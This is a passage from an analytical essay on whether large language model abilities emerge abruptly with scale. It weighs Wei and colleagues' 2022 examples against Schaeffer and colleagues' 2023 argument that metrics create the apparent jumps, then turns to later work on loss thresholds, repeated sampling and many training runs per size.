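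"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" illustrated its definition with eight tasks whose prompts included one or a few worked examples. It used results from GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM, as well as Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

| Task | Smallest models that scored clearly above chance (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, and two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 at 13 billion; LaMDA at 68 billion |
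| Converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling | GPT-3 and LaMDA at about the same sizes |
| Unscrambling the letters of a word | GPT-3 and LaMDA at about the same sizes |
| Answering questions in Persian | PaLM at 62 billion |
| TruthfulQA, whose questions its authors chose because GPT-3 answered them falsely | Gopher at 280 billion; no GPT-3 model |
| Applying concepts such as compass directions to a grid made of text | GPT-3 at 175 billion |
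| MMLU | Chinchilla at 70 billion; GPT-3 at 175 billion; Gopher at 280 billion |
| Word in Context | PaLM at 540 billion |

The GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters could do some of the arithmetic problems, while a LaMDA model with 29 billion scored close to zero, even though each took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train. The threshold therefore depends on something besides parameters and compute, such as the training data or how the model splits numbers into tokens.

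### The Word in Context case

Each question in the Word in Context benchmark contains two sentences, and the model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in both. Given one worked example, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture, which reads text from left to right, or its training objective of predicting the next token. They proposed training an equally large bidirectional model, which can use the text on both sides of a word.

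PaLM also processes text from left to right, but its score rose well above chance when Google increased its size from 62 to 540 billion parameters, using about nine times as much compute. Scaling was enough, without the changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

This is good evidence that people who know a model well can misjudge what further scaling will do. It is much weaker evidence of an abrupt change, since there was no PaLM model between 62 and 540 billion parameters. It also gives only limited support to the novelty claim. BERT-Large, a bidirectional model with about 340 million parameters, had already learned to compare word meanings, reaching about 70% after training on examples of the task. PaLM could do the task from an example in its prompt, which is a new way of using the ability.

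### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it improved large models but had no effect on small ones or made them worse. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples with intermediate steps and the model writes out its own before answering. On mathematical word problems, this did better than ordinary prompting only when LaMDA reached about 68 billion parameters.

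Similarly, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but improved those with about 100 billion. For eight-digit addition, training a model to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" began to help at 40 million parameters. Techniques that seem alike, such as chain-of-thought prompting and scratchpads, can therefore start to help at model sizes more than a thousandfold apart.

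A threshold for a technique need not involve an abrupt change. Suppose that ordinary prompting scores 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% at four increasing model sizes, and chain-of-thought prompting scores 2%, 5%, 8% and 11%. Both improve steadily, but chain-of-thought prompting is worse for the two smaller models and better for the two larger ones. These cases therefore support the abruptness claim only if the gain from the technique rises suddenly after the curves cross.

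The results still mattered in practice, because someone who tested chain-of-thought prompting only on small models would have concluded that it was useless. But the scale at which a technique starts to work can fall quickly once people try to improve it. Soon after the first experiments on instruction following, another group got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture.

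### What happened to the loss

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden, especially when answers are long or involve several steps. To investigate, they measured LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on six BIG-bench tasks, three that required written answers and three that were multiple choice. On all six, the usual scores stayed near chance for models trained with up to about 10²² operations.

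The loss fell on all six tasks, which suggests that the smaller models were improving steadily before the jump. Under the novelty claim, small models lack the ability, so this improvement seems to count against the claim.

But a model's loss can fall without the model gaining any part of the ability. Suppose the answer to an addition problem is a single token. A model that guesses evenly over GPT-2's whole vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats. If it learns only that the answer is a whole number below 1,000, its loss falls to 6.9 nats even though it still can't add.

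In the multiple-choice results, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, which Wei and colleagues attributed to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. For example, on two questions with two options each, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.01 on the other. Its average loss would be 2.31 nats for the correct options and the same for the wrong ones. A larger model that gave every option a probability of 0.5 would reduce both losses to 0.69 nats, but it would be no better at telling correct options from wrong ones.

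At a larger scale, the probabilities of the right and wrong options separated, and accuracy rose. The loss on the three written tasks also began to fall faster at about the scale where their scores jumped. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found a similar separation on six BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness. The separation began in models with 30 and 175 billion parameters when their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on ordinary text fell below 8, which is a loss of about 2.08 nats. On 12 tasks with high linearity, accuracy rose gradually.

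So the loss results show that small models were changing in ways the usual scores missed, but not that they were gradually acquiring the abilities in question. Wei and colleagues also could not use these results to predict where the jumps would occur.

Wei and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that exact match could not be the whole explanation. First, on three written tasks, the jump remained under every metric that BIG-bench provided, including some that give partial credit. This is less convincing for arithmetic, because metrics that compare whole words may give 2724 no credit when the answer is 9724. Second, five of the eight examples are classification tasks, in which the model picks an option rather than writing a long answer that could be partly right. This answers the objection to exact match, but multiple-choice accuracy is also discontinuous, and the 2023 argument covered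 that case too.

### Few model sizes

The claim that abilities emerge abruptly depends on how much scale separates the models before and after a jump. Gopher's largest model used 43 times as much compute as its next largest. The ratio was 66 for Chinchilla and 14 for GPT-3, and PaLM had only three sizes. Gopher's MMLU score could have risen by six or seven points with every doubling of compute and still have gone from chance to 60% between its two largest models.

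Suppose that models of four sizes score 10%, 12%, 14% and 70%. Their breakthroughness is 30. If a fifth model, between the two largest in size, scored 40%, breakthroughness would fall to 3.3, even though the original four scores had not changed. If the fifth model scored 15% instead, breakthroughness would stay at 30 and the case for an abrupt change would be stronger.

LaMDA provides better evidence because it came in 13 sizes, spanning a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. At least on the usual metric, its arithmetic score rose from near zero to well above zero within a fairly narrow part of that range, a fivefold increase in compute.

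Random variation makes the curves harder to interpret, since developers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on a counting task, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Some series of models improved almost linearly with size, while others had a sharp breakthrough. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, so the effect may be smaller in models like GPT-3, but one training run per size can't rule it out.

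Some of the test sets were also small. One of the six tasks in the loss experiment had only 32 questions. On a test of that length with four options per question, a model that guesses will usually score between about 10% and 40%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* leaves out figure-of-speech detection for a similar reason.

Combining different families of models gives researchers many more data points. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* recounts that Sun and Wang did this in 2025 with two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But if each family jumps at a different size, combining them produces a gradual curve. Their result shows that size alone does not determine when a jump occurs, but individual families may still jump abruptly.

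### How the tasks were chosen

Wei and colleagues collected the eight examples because they showed emergence, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common it is. In an appendix to the paper, two of the researchers classified all 210 BIG-bench tasks by looking at their scaling curves. By a count of their lists, 58 tasks improved smoothly, 67 were emergent, and 45 stayed at chance for every model. The other 40 were too noisy or did not fit these categories.

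Emergent tasks were therefore slightly more than half of the 125 that improved either smoothly or abruptly. The proportion is probably lower for the things people ordinarily ask models to do. BIG-bench's contributors had looked for tasks that models could not yet do, and scores on such tasks are more likely to start at chance and rise later.

The classification also involved judgement. Wei and colleagues classified the chemical-elements task as improving smoothly, even though the BIG-bench paper had given it as an example of high breakthroughness. They presented TruthfulQA as an emergent task based on Gopher's results, but found no relation between score and scale in BIG-bench's version.

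The 42 tasks that emerged only with PaLM are the most doubtful evidence for the novelty claim. On 14 of them, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models trained with more compute did not. PaLM's training data had more code and non-English text, and PaLM split numbers into separate digits. So although PaLM could do something new on these 14 tasks, the results don't show that its size was the reason.

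### Thresholds that vary between families

Wei and colleagues accepted that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data or training methods might produce the ability in a smaller model. This makes it hard to treat scale as the control parameter of a phase transition, because the transition in a random graph occurs at a fixed average number of links per node.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggested that loss on ordinary text might sometimes be a better guide to a model's abilities than size. But its MMLU results did not show whether loss or compute was the better guide, because the two were closely correlated across the Gopher and Chinchilla models. Those models do suggest that compute is a better guide than parameter count, since Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and about the same training compute.

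The varying thresholds support part of the claim that emergent abilities are unforeseeable, because a developer who knew the scale at which an ability appeared in GPT-3 would not know exactly when to expect it in LaMDA. But the thresholds could also vary for a more ordinary reason, that researchers were using the wrong measure of scale and would have made better predictions with the right one.

The type of task was little help in predicting emergence either. Wei and colleagues expected reasoning and arithmetic to be especially prone to it, but analogical reasoning and distinguishing between senses of a word had unusually high shares of emergent tasks, while logical reasoning and mathematics did not. On MMLU, the largest jumps were in the humanities and social sciences, and the smallest in science and mathematics.

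Ye and colleagues found more regularity when they trained a program to predict BIG-bench scores from 56,143 earlier results. On randomly chosen test results, it explained 94% of the variation for emergent tasks and 95% for the others. But its training data often included the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples in the prompt. Predicting a score with that information is much easier than predicting a jump before anyone has trained a model large enough to show it.

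## The 2023 argument that the jumps come from the metric

By 2023 several researchers suspected that scoring rules could make gradual progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, expressed this idea as a formula and tested its consequences. They argued that as models grow, their chance of getting each token right improves smoothly, and that the jumps appear when researchers convert this chance into a score. They defined emergent abilities as changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, and they disputed those two properties without denying that larger models can do more.

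Boaz Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, illustrates the argument with an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump rises steadily with training, but someone who records only whether the athlete clears the hurdle will see a long run of failures and then a quick change to success.

### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that the loss per token on a task's answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

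loss = (N/c)^(−a)

Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the probability of the correct token is

p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a))

This rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Now suppose that the correct answer has L tokens and the metric gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors on different tokens are independent, then

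exact match ≈ p^L

The token edit distance is roughly the number of wrong tokens, which on average is

wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

For answers of ten tokens, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same improvement:

| Chance of each token being right (p) | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 10.7% |
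| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 removes one wrong token from the average answer and adds 8 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 also removes one wrong token, but it adds 24 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent and that their derivation uses a rough approximation. When errors are not independent, the formula can predict a score that is much too low. Suppose that a model gets every token right on easy sums but only 60% of tokens right on hard ones, and that half the sums are hard. It gets 80% of tokens right on average, so the formula gives an exact-match score of 10.7% for ten-token answers. The true score would be about 50%, because the model gets all the easy sums right and almost none of the hard ones. When errors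 cluster in this way, exact match distorts the improvement less than the formula implies.

For multiple-choice questions, the distortion comes from a threshold, since a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option the highest probability. I find this part of the argument less complete, because a step on each question does not necessarily produce a step in the overall score. If some questions are harder than others, models will start answering them correctly at different sizes, and the percentage of right answers will rise gradually. The score jumps only if models start answering many questions correctly at about the same size. That could happen when the questions are very similar, but the metric alone does not explain it.

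### Small tests and missing models

Schaeffer and colleagues add two reasons why a smooth curve might look like a jump. One is that a test with few questions cannot measure very low scores. If a model gets each token right half the time, it will get about one in 1,000 ten-token answers entirely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right, and researchers could see that its ability was low but not zero.

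The other reason is that developers train few large models, so there may be none in the range where the score climbs. This is the reason that weakens the evidence from Gopher and PaLM.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument's predictions on models from the GPT-3 family. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance instead, the improvement was smooth.

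The comparison is well designed because both charts use the same models. It shows that the choice of metric strongly affected how abrupt the improvement looked.

The researchers also generated more test questions, and on these larger tests even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. Under the formula, for example, a model that gets 60% of one-digit answers right should get 36% of two-digit answers and 8% of five-digit answers right. The result counts somewhat against the novelty claim, because models that had seemed unable to do the task sometimes succeeded. But a model could also get an occasional answer right by estimating the rough size of the sum and guessing the remaining digits.

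The experiment's main weakness is that OpenAI gave the public access to only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the experiment lacked the 13-billion-parameter model, the smallest to score well above zero on three-digit addition. Four points can fit a smooth curve without showing what happens between them.

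### The survey of BIG-bench

Other developers had not released their models, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears abruptly, it should do so under every reasonable metric. They calculated breakthroughness, which they called the emergence score, for each combination of task, metric and model family. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench's contributors preferred for their tasks, at most five showed possible emergence.

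A high emergence score only suggests a jump, so "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used a list of emergent tasks that Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 paper, had compiled by hand. Only four of the 39 metrics appeared in the list, and two of them, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for over 92% of the claimed cases.

The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench's tasks use these two metrics. Their 92% share of the jumps would be strong evidence if they accounted for 40% of all the results, but unremarkable if they accounted for 90%. Counting how many of the 39 metrics show jumps has a similar problem, because many of them may apply to only one or two tasks and so have few chances to show a jump.

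Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that researchers who examine enough combinations will find some jumps by chance. They estimated that BIG-bench had about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million. Those figures multiply to 88,000, but the warning still holds. It applies most clearly to the eight tasks that Wei and colleagues had picked as illustrations. It less convincingly explains the full classification, in which about a third of the tasks were emergent.

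BIG-bench included enough information about LaMDA's outputs to rescore them. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and calculated the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

This supports the argument, but the Brier score can also improve when a model merely becomes less confident in its wrong answers. Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this in their loss results for LaMDA, so some of the smooth improvement may come from better-calibrated guessing.

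### Jumps made on purpose

If metrics can create jumps, researchers should be able to produce jumps where nobody has reported any. Schaeffer and colleagues chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had seen the abilities of such models change abruptly as the models grew.

The researchers used the CIFAR-100 collection of photographs to train small autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then try to reconstruct it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the networks seemed to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images.

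"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports similar jumps in two kinds of image classifier when a network got credit only for labelling every image in a group correctly. One was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets. The other was a family of convolutional networks, a common design for images, trained on handwritten digits. If a network's accuracy on single digits rises from 80% to 98%, its chance of labelling ten in a row correctly rises from 11% to 82%, although it has not learned anything qualitatively new.

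These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a convincing jump, though they do not show that metrics produced the jumps in language models. A chart of scores that stay flat and then rise is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in the network.

### The steepness that remains

The formula also implies how much larger a model must become to go from failure to success. Schaeffer and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it uses only their formula and published scores.

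Exact match is 10% when the total loss over the whole answer is 2.303 nats, and 90% when it is 0.105 nats. The loss per token therefore has to fall by a factor of 21.9, whatever the length of the answer. Since loss is proportional to N^(−a), the number of parameters has to grow by a factor of

21.9^(1/a)

With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, this factor is more than 10¹⁷. A model with a billion parameters that scored 10% would have to grow to about 4 × 10²⁶ parameters to score 90%. So if the loss on arithmetic answers fell only as fast as the average loss on web text, exact-match scores would have risen too slowly to notice instead of jumping. For scores to rise from 10% to 90% within a hundredfold increase in parameters, the exponent a would have to be at least 0.67.

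With a longer answer, each token has to be more reliable before exact match starts to climb, so the rise occurs at a larger model size. On a chart with a logarithmic size axis, the curve moves to the right but keeps exactly the same shape, so the rise is no narrower. The jump can still look more dramatic, because more of the models on the chart will be in the flat part of the curve.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report scores that we can compare with the formula. They trained models of eight sizes on 300 billion tokens each. The table shows how often each model got three-digit addition right after seeing 50 worked examples. The last column is the cube root of the score, which is roughly how often the model would get each digit right if its errors were independent and every answer had three digits.

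| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% | 11% |
| 350 million | 0.45% | 17% |
| 760 million | 0.30% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% | 18% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% | 20% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% | 21% |
| 13 billion | 8.4% | 44% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% | 93% |

For the three largest models, the scores fit the formula with an exponent between 0.93 and 0.97. With an exponent of 0.94, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a 27-fold increase in parameters, which is easy to mistake for a jump when a family has only a few large models. The curve through these three points can therefore be smooth, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue.

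But the curve for loss on the sums is about twelve times as steep as the curve for overall loss, comparing exponents. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the loss on ordinary text falls by 5% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The loss on the sums, as implied by the scores, fell by 47%. Exact match did not cause this difference, because converting the scores back into loss removes its effect. The argument about metrics does not explain why these models improved much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

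For the smaller models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the scores imply an exponent of only about 0.08. The formula, fitted to the smallest and largest of these models and then extrapolated, would have predicted that GPT-3 would get about 3% of the sums right, but it actually got 80%.

The jump in scores at around 10 billion parameters could hide a steep but smooth improvement. A model that gets the first digit of a three-digit answer right and guesses the other two will be right 1% of the time, so the low scores may come mostly from guessing. To tell whether learning suddenly sped up or improved smoothly, developers would need the probabilities that each model gave to the correct answers, not just the scores.

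Exact match does not always produce a jump either. Brown and colleagues also asked their models to restore words whose letters had been cycled, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". With 100 examples in the prompt, the share of exactly right answers rose gradually from 5% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest, which implies an exponent of about 0.16. The same eight models improved gradually on this task and steeply on another under the same kind of metric, so the metric cannot explain the difference between the two tasks.

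A smooth curve can also hide changes in how a model fails. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) examined the probabilities that GPT-3 models gave to different answers when asked for 6 times 4. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to the ones in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest confidently chose 24. When asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, medium-sized models answered "George Washington" to both, and only larger ones distinguished the two questions.

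In both cases, the loss on the correct answer improved smoothly, but Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues still described distinct "phases of learning". Their description fits the novelty claim better than the abruptness claim. Naming Washington as the second president is a recognisably different stage from not understanding that the question is about presidents, even if no sharp boundary separates them.

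### Objections about what matters

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Jason Wei accepted that some tasks improve smoothly when researchers change the metric, but replied that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is perhaps closer than −2.591, but Wei thought that giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to test whether the model can add. He also argued for measuring the behaviour that people want because benchmarks influence what researchers try to improve.

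Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They also say they know of no studies on whether people judge answers by a threshold. They advise researchers who prefer a strict metric to use enough test questions to measure low scores accurately.

I think Wei is right that exact match matters in practice. If a program has ten steps that must all be correct, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance that the program works from 35% to 90%. For users, that could turn a model from a novelty into something useful for real work. The same arithmetic would apply to a harmful task with many steps, so people who worry about dangerous abilities can't ignore a jump just because it has a simple explanation.

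But this reply does not show that anything abrupt happens in the model. The program becomes useful suddenly because ten probabilities are multiplied together, which would happen even if the network's organisation had not changed.

### Objections about forecasting

Wei's other main objection is that a smooth metric is valuable only if it lets researchers predict the score they care about. He described how they might do this by measuring loss and accuracy on small models, extrapolating the loss to a large model, and converting the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy. When he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do it.

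Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* She said Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had not explained how to predict which metrics would show a sudden improvement or when, so in that sense the abilities were still unpredictable.

Barak explains that performance on a task that requires many correct steps will rise sharply even if each step improves smoothly. We know the steps in arithmetic, but for many reasoning tasks we may not know them until somebody has solved the task. He concludes that even if we could perfectly forecast a model's loss, we might not be able to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

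Schaeffer and colleagues answer that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that researchers should consider in advance how a metric will transform the loss. The advice is sensible, but they did not use it to forecast the performance of an untested model. Their successful predictions were about the results of rescoring or retesting existing models. These predictions support their explanation of the jumps, but don't show that anyone could have foreseen the jumps. The paper therefore weakens the claim that the jumps are abrupt more than the claim that they are unforeseeable.

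### Objections about the shape of the curve

On some tasks, changing the metric does not seem to remove the jump. Wei pointed to converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, a task on which LaMDA's cross-entropy loss itself has a large kink. He also repeated the 2022 paper's point that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. In Quanta Magazine, Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised the 2023 paper for breaking multistep tasks into their components, but said that jumps can remain even with continuous metrics or single-step tasks.

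Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly, while others only seem to because of the metric. They discuss a proposal by Ethan Caballero and others that scaling laws contain breaks, where one power law replaces another. They also mention a hypothesis by Eric Michaud and others that models learn language in discrete pieces, so a task becomes possible only once a model has learned every piece it needs.

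Wei also described tasks on which performance gets worse over several increases in model size and then rises sharply, which the formula cannot easily accommodate. In the formula, exact match always rises when p rises, so a steady improvement in p cannot produce a decline. If larger models do worse on exact match, they must have become less likely to produce the right tokens on at least some questions. These cases show that performance on a task does not always follow a simple smooth trend, although the later rise need not be abrupt.

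Wei also answered critics who blamed the jumps on the logarithmic size axis. He replotted the arithmetic results on an ordinary axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The GPT-3 scores for three-digit addition support this finding. Accuracy rises by an average of 0.1 points per extra billion parameters up to 6.7 billion, 1.2 points between 6.7 and 13 billion, and 0.4 points from 13 to 175 billion.

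He was more willing to accept that the curve would look continuous if developers trained enough sizes of model. Nobody expects one extra parameter to turn a useless model into an excellent one. He considered it important that performance stays flat below some size and then starts to rise, so the flat part gives no warning. He contrasted this with GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI could predict on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that emergent abilities can't be foreseen, but it gives up the strongest claim about abruptness, that an ability appears all at once.

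### The paper's claims and the publicity

The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues was influential and won an Outstanding Paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. After reading the critique, one blogger who had written enthusiastically about a "phase transition" in language models published *Emergence? in large language models (revised edition)* (2024) and admitted to not having done enough homework.

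Schaeffer and colleagues ask in their title whether emergent abilities are a mirage, but their conclusions are more cautious. They claim that some reported emergent abilities seem to be products of the analysis, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They also note that they could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of the best-known examples.

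Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). He said there was no evidence that with bigger models the whole is "greater than the sum of its parts". The article's subtitle made the stronger claim that the whole is not greater, and presented it as a finding.

The experiments cannot support either statement, because Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo compared ways of scoring a model's answers and did not examine how the model's parts work together to produce them. A network might reorganise gradually while its scores change smoothly, or its exact-match score might jump sharply without any reorganisation.

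Schaeffer also told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Such a forecast would require someone to choose a metric in advance, measure it on smaller models and correctly predict how a larger one will perform. The GPT-3 addition scores show how badly a forecast can fail when the only available measurement is a score close to zero.

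## Whether jumps remain under continuous metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues had to work with four GPT-3 models and answers that other developers had published. Later researchers trained their own models, so they could choose the sizes, test models partway through training and record the probability of each answer. They checked whether abilities still appear abruptly under metrics other than exact match and accuracy.

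### Ability plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

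On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

The change of axis matters because a small model trained for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored nearly the same at equal loss, but their scores fell on separate curves for most benchmarks when plotted against compute.

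A threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size, but one that moves. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L to 2.2 gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ (2.2 − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose N₀ is 0.1 billion and α is 0.3. The ability then appears at 5.5 billion parameters if L∞ is 1.9, but at 1 billion if more training data lowers L∞ to 1.7. Differences in training data could therefore explain part of the variation in thresholds between model families in 2022.

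The new axis did not create the flat part of the curve, because replacing size with a quantity that changes smoothly with size can stretch or squeeze a curve but can't add or remove a corner.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to test whether the jumps came from using accuracy as the metric. The average probability of the correct option stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold, and then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving four options equal probability. A small test can't explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because with 14,042 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is only about 0.4 percentage points.

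This is the best evidence against a pure metric explanation, but it covers only two of the four benchmarks. Du and colleagues scored the word problems by exact match alone. Solving a word problem takes several correct steps, so the 2023 argument could still explain the flat stretch on GSM8K.

Du and colleagues also questioned one of Schaeffer and colleagues' main 2023 results, that LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. On a test of Swahili proverbs, the smallest LaMDA model had a Brier score of 0.25, which would be far better than guessing if the score were a plain sum over the options. Du and colleagues therefore suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the sum by the number of options. If so, an even guess scores 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks. The smooth curves would then mostly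 show models approaching an even guess. This is an inference from a published chart, but it fits signs in the 2022 loss results that guesses became better calibrated.

Scores on MMLU and C-Eval rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, much as the giant cluster in a random graph starts to form at one link per node and then grows as links are added. The result is therefore better evidence for a definite starting point than for a sudden jump. Even the starting point could be a smooth bend in the curve if the earliest gains were too small to distinguish from guessing.

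The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply generally, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens. Loss is also not always a reliable guide to ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the survey by Berti and colleagues, describes work by Elhady and others in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

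### Sampling until a model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. They had a model attempt the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until it had succeeded once or twice or had made about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 2,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 2,000.

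Hu and colleagues, like Wei, wanted to explain the score people care about. They accepted the 2023 paper's advice to measure low scores more finely but rejected its switch to other metrics.

Estimates from a single success are rough and tend to be too high. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000, because a lucky early success produces a much higher estimate. This matters less when comparing models measured the same way.

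Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing short programs, working out dates, and identifying films from strings of emoji. The emoji task was a well-known example of a breakthrough in BIG-bench. On all three tasks, small models succeeded at rates that a normal test would record as zero. These rates rose steadily with model size and closely followed the 2023 formula for exact match, which can be written as exp(−cN^(−α)), with constants c and α for each task. Under this formula, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line.

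For these tasks, the flat part of the curve was a measurement problem. But even the largest model named the right film in only about 0.26% of attempts, so the emoji experiment covers only the range where an ordinary test would detect almost no correct answers. It does not show how steeply success rises beyond that range.

The results differed on eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual rule from examples in its prompt. On five of them, the line bent downwards as models grew, so success rates improved faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, leaving too few points to determine the line's shape.

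Suppose two tasks both have a success rate of 0.01% at 10 million parameters and 10% at 1 billion. If the first follows the formula, its rate at 100 million is 1%. If the second accelerates, its rate at 100 million might be only 0.1%. Someone who fitted the formula to the two smaller models on the second task would predict about 0.6% for the largest, so the actual 10% would be much more surprising than on the first task, even though neither curve contains a break.

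GPT-3's addition scores bend in the same direction, though lucky guesses may account for part of the bend.

Accelerated emergence is a problem for the common explanation that jumps come from tasks with many steps. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula, the whole task can't accelerate in their sense. At first the steps that improve quickly raise the success rate, but later the slowest-improving step limits it, so the line bends the other way. They suggested instead that a model might have several mechanisms for the same task, with the best one determining its success. A curve based on two mechanisms fit the scores better, but it has more adjustable terms, and they described their check of this idea as superficial.

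The evidence for acceleration comes from small models and only 20 questions per task. The method also can't test the MMLU threshold, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, which hides any slight improvement.

### Many training runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues, whose counting experiment produced both smooth and abrupt curves, ran a similar experiment on addition. At each model size, they trained 200 small transformers with different random seeds. A seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40.

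At many model sizes, some runs learned a method that also worked on longer sums, others failed almost completely, and few ended up in between. As models grew, their average accuracy and the proportion of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Some invented numbers show how this can look like a threshold. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and larger models succeed more often:

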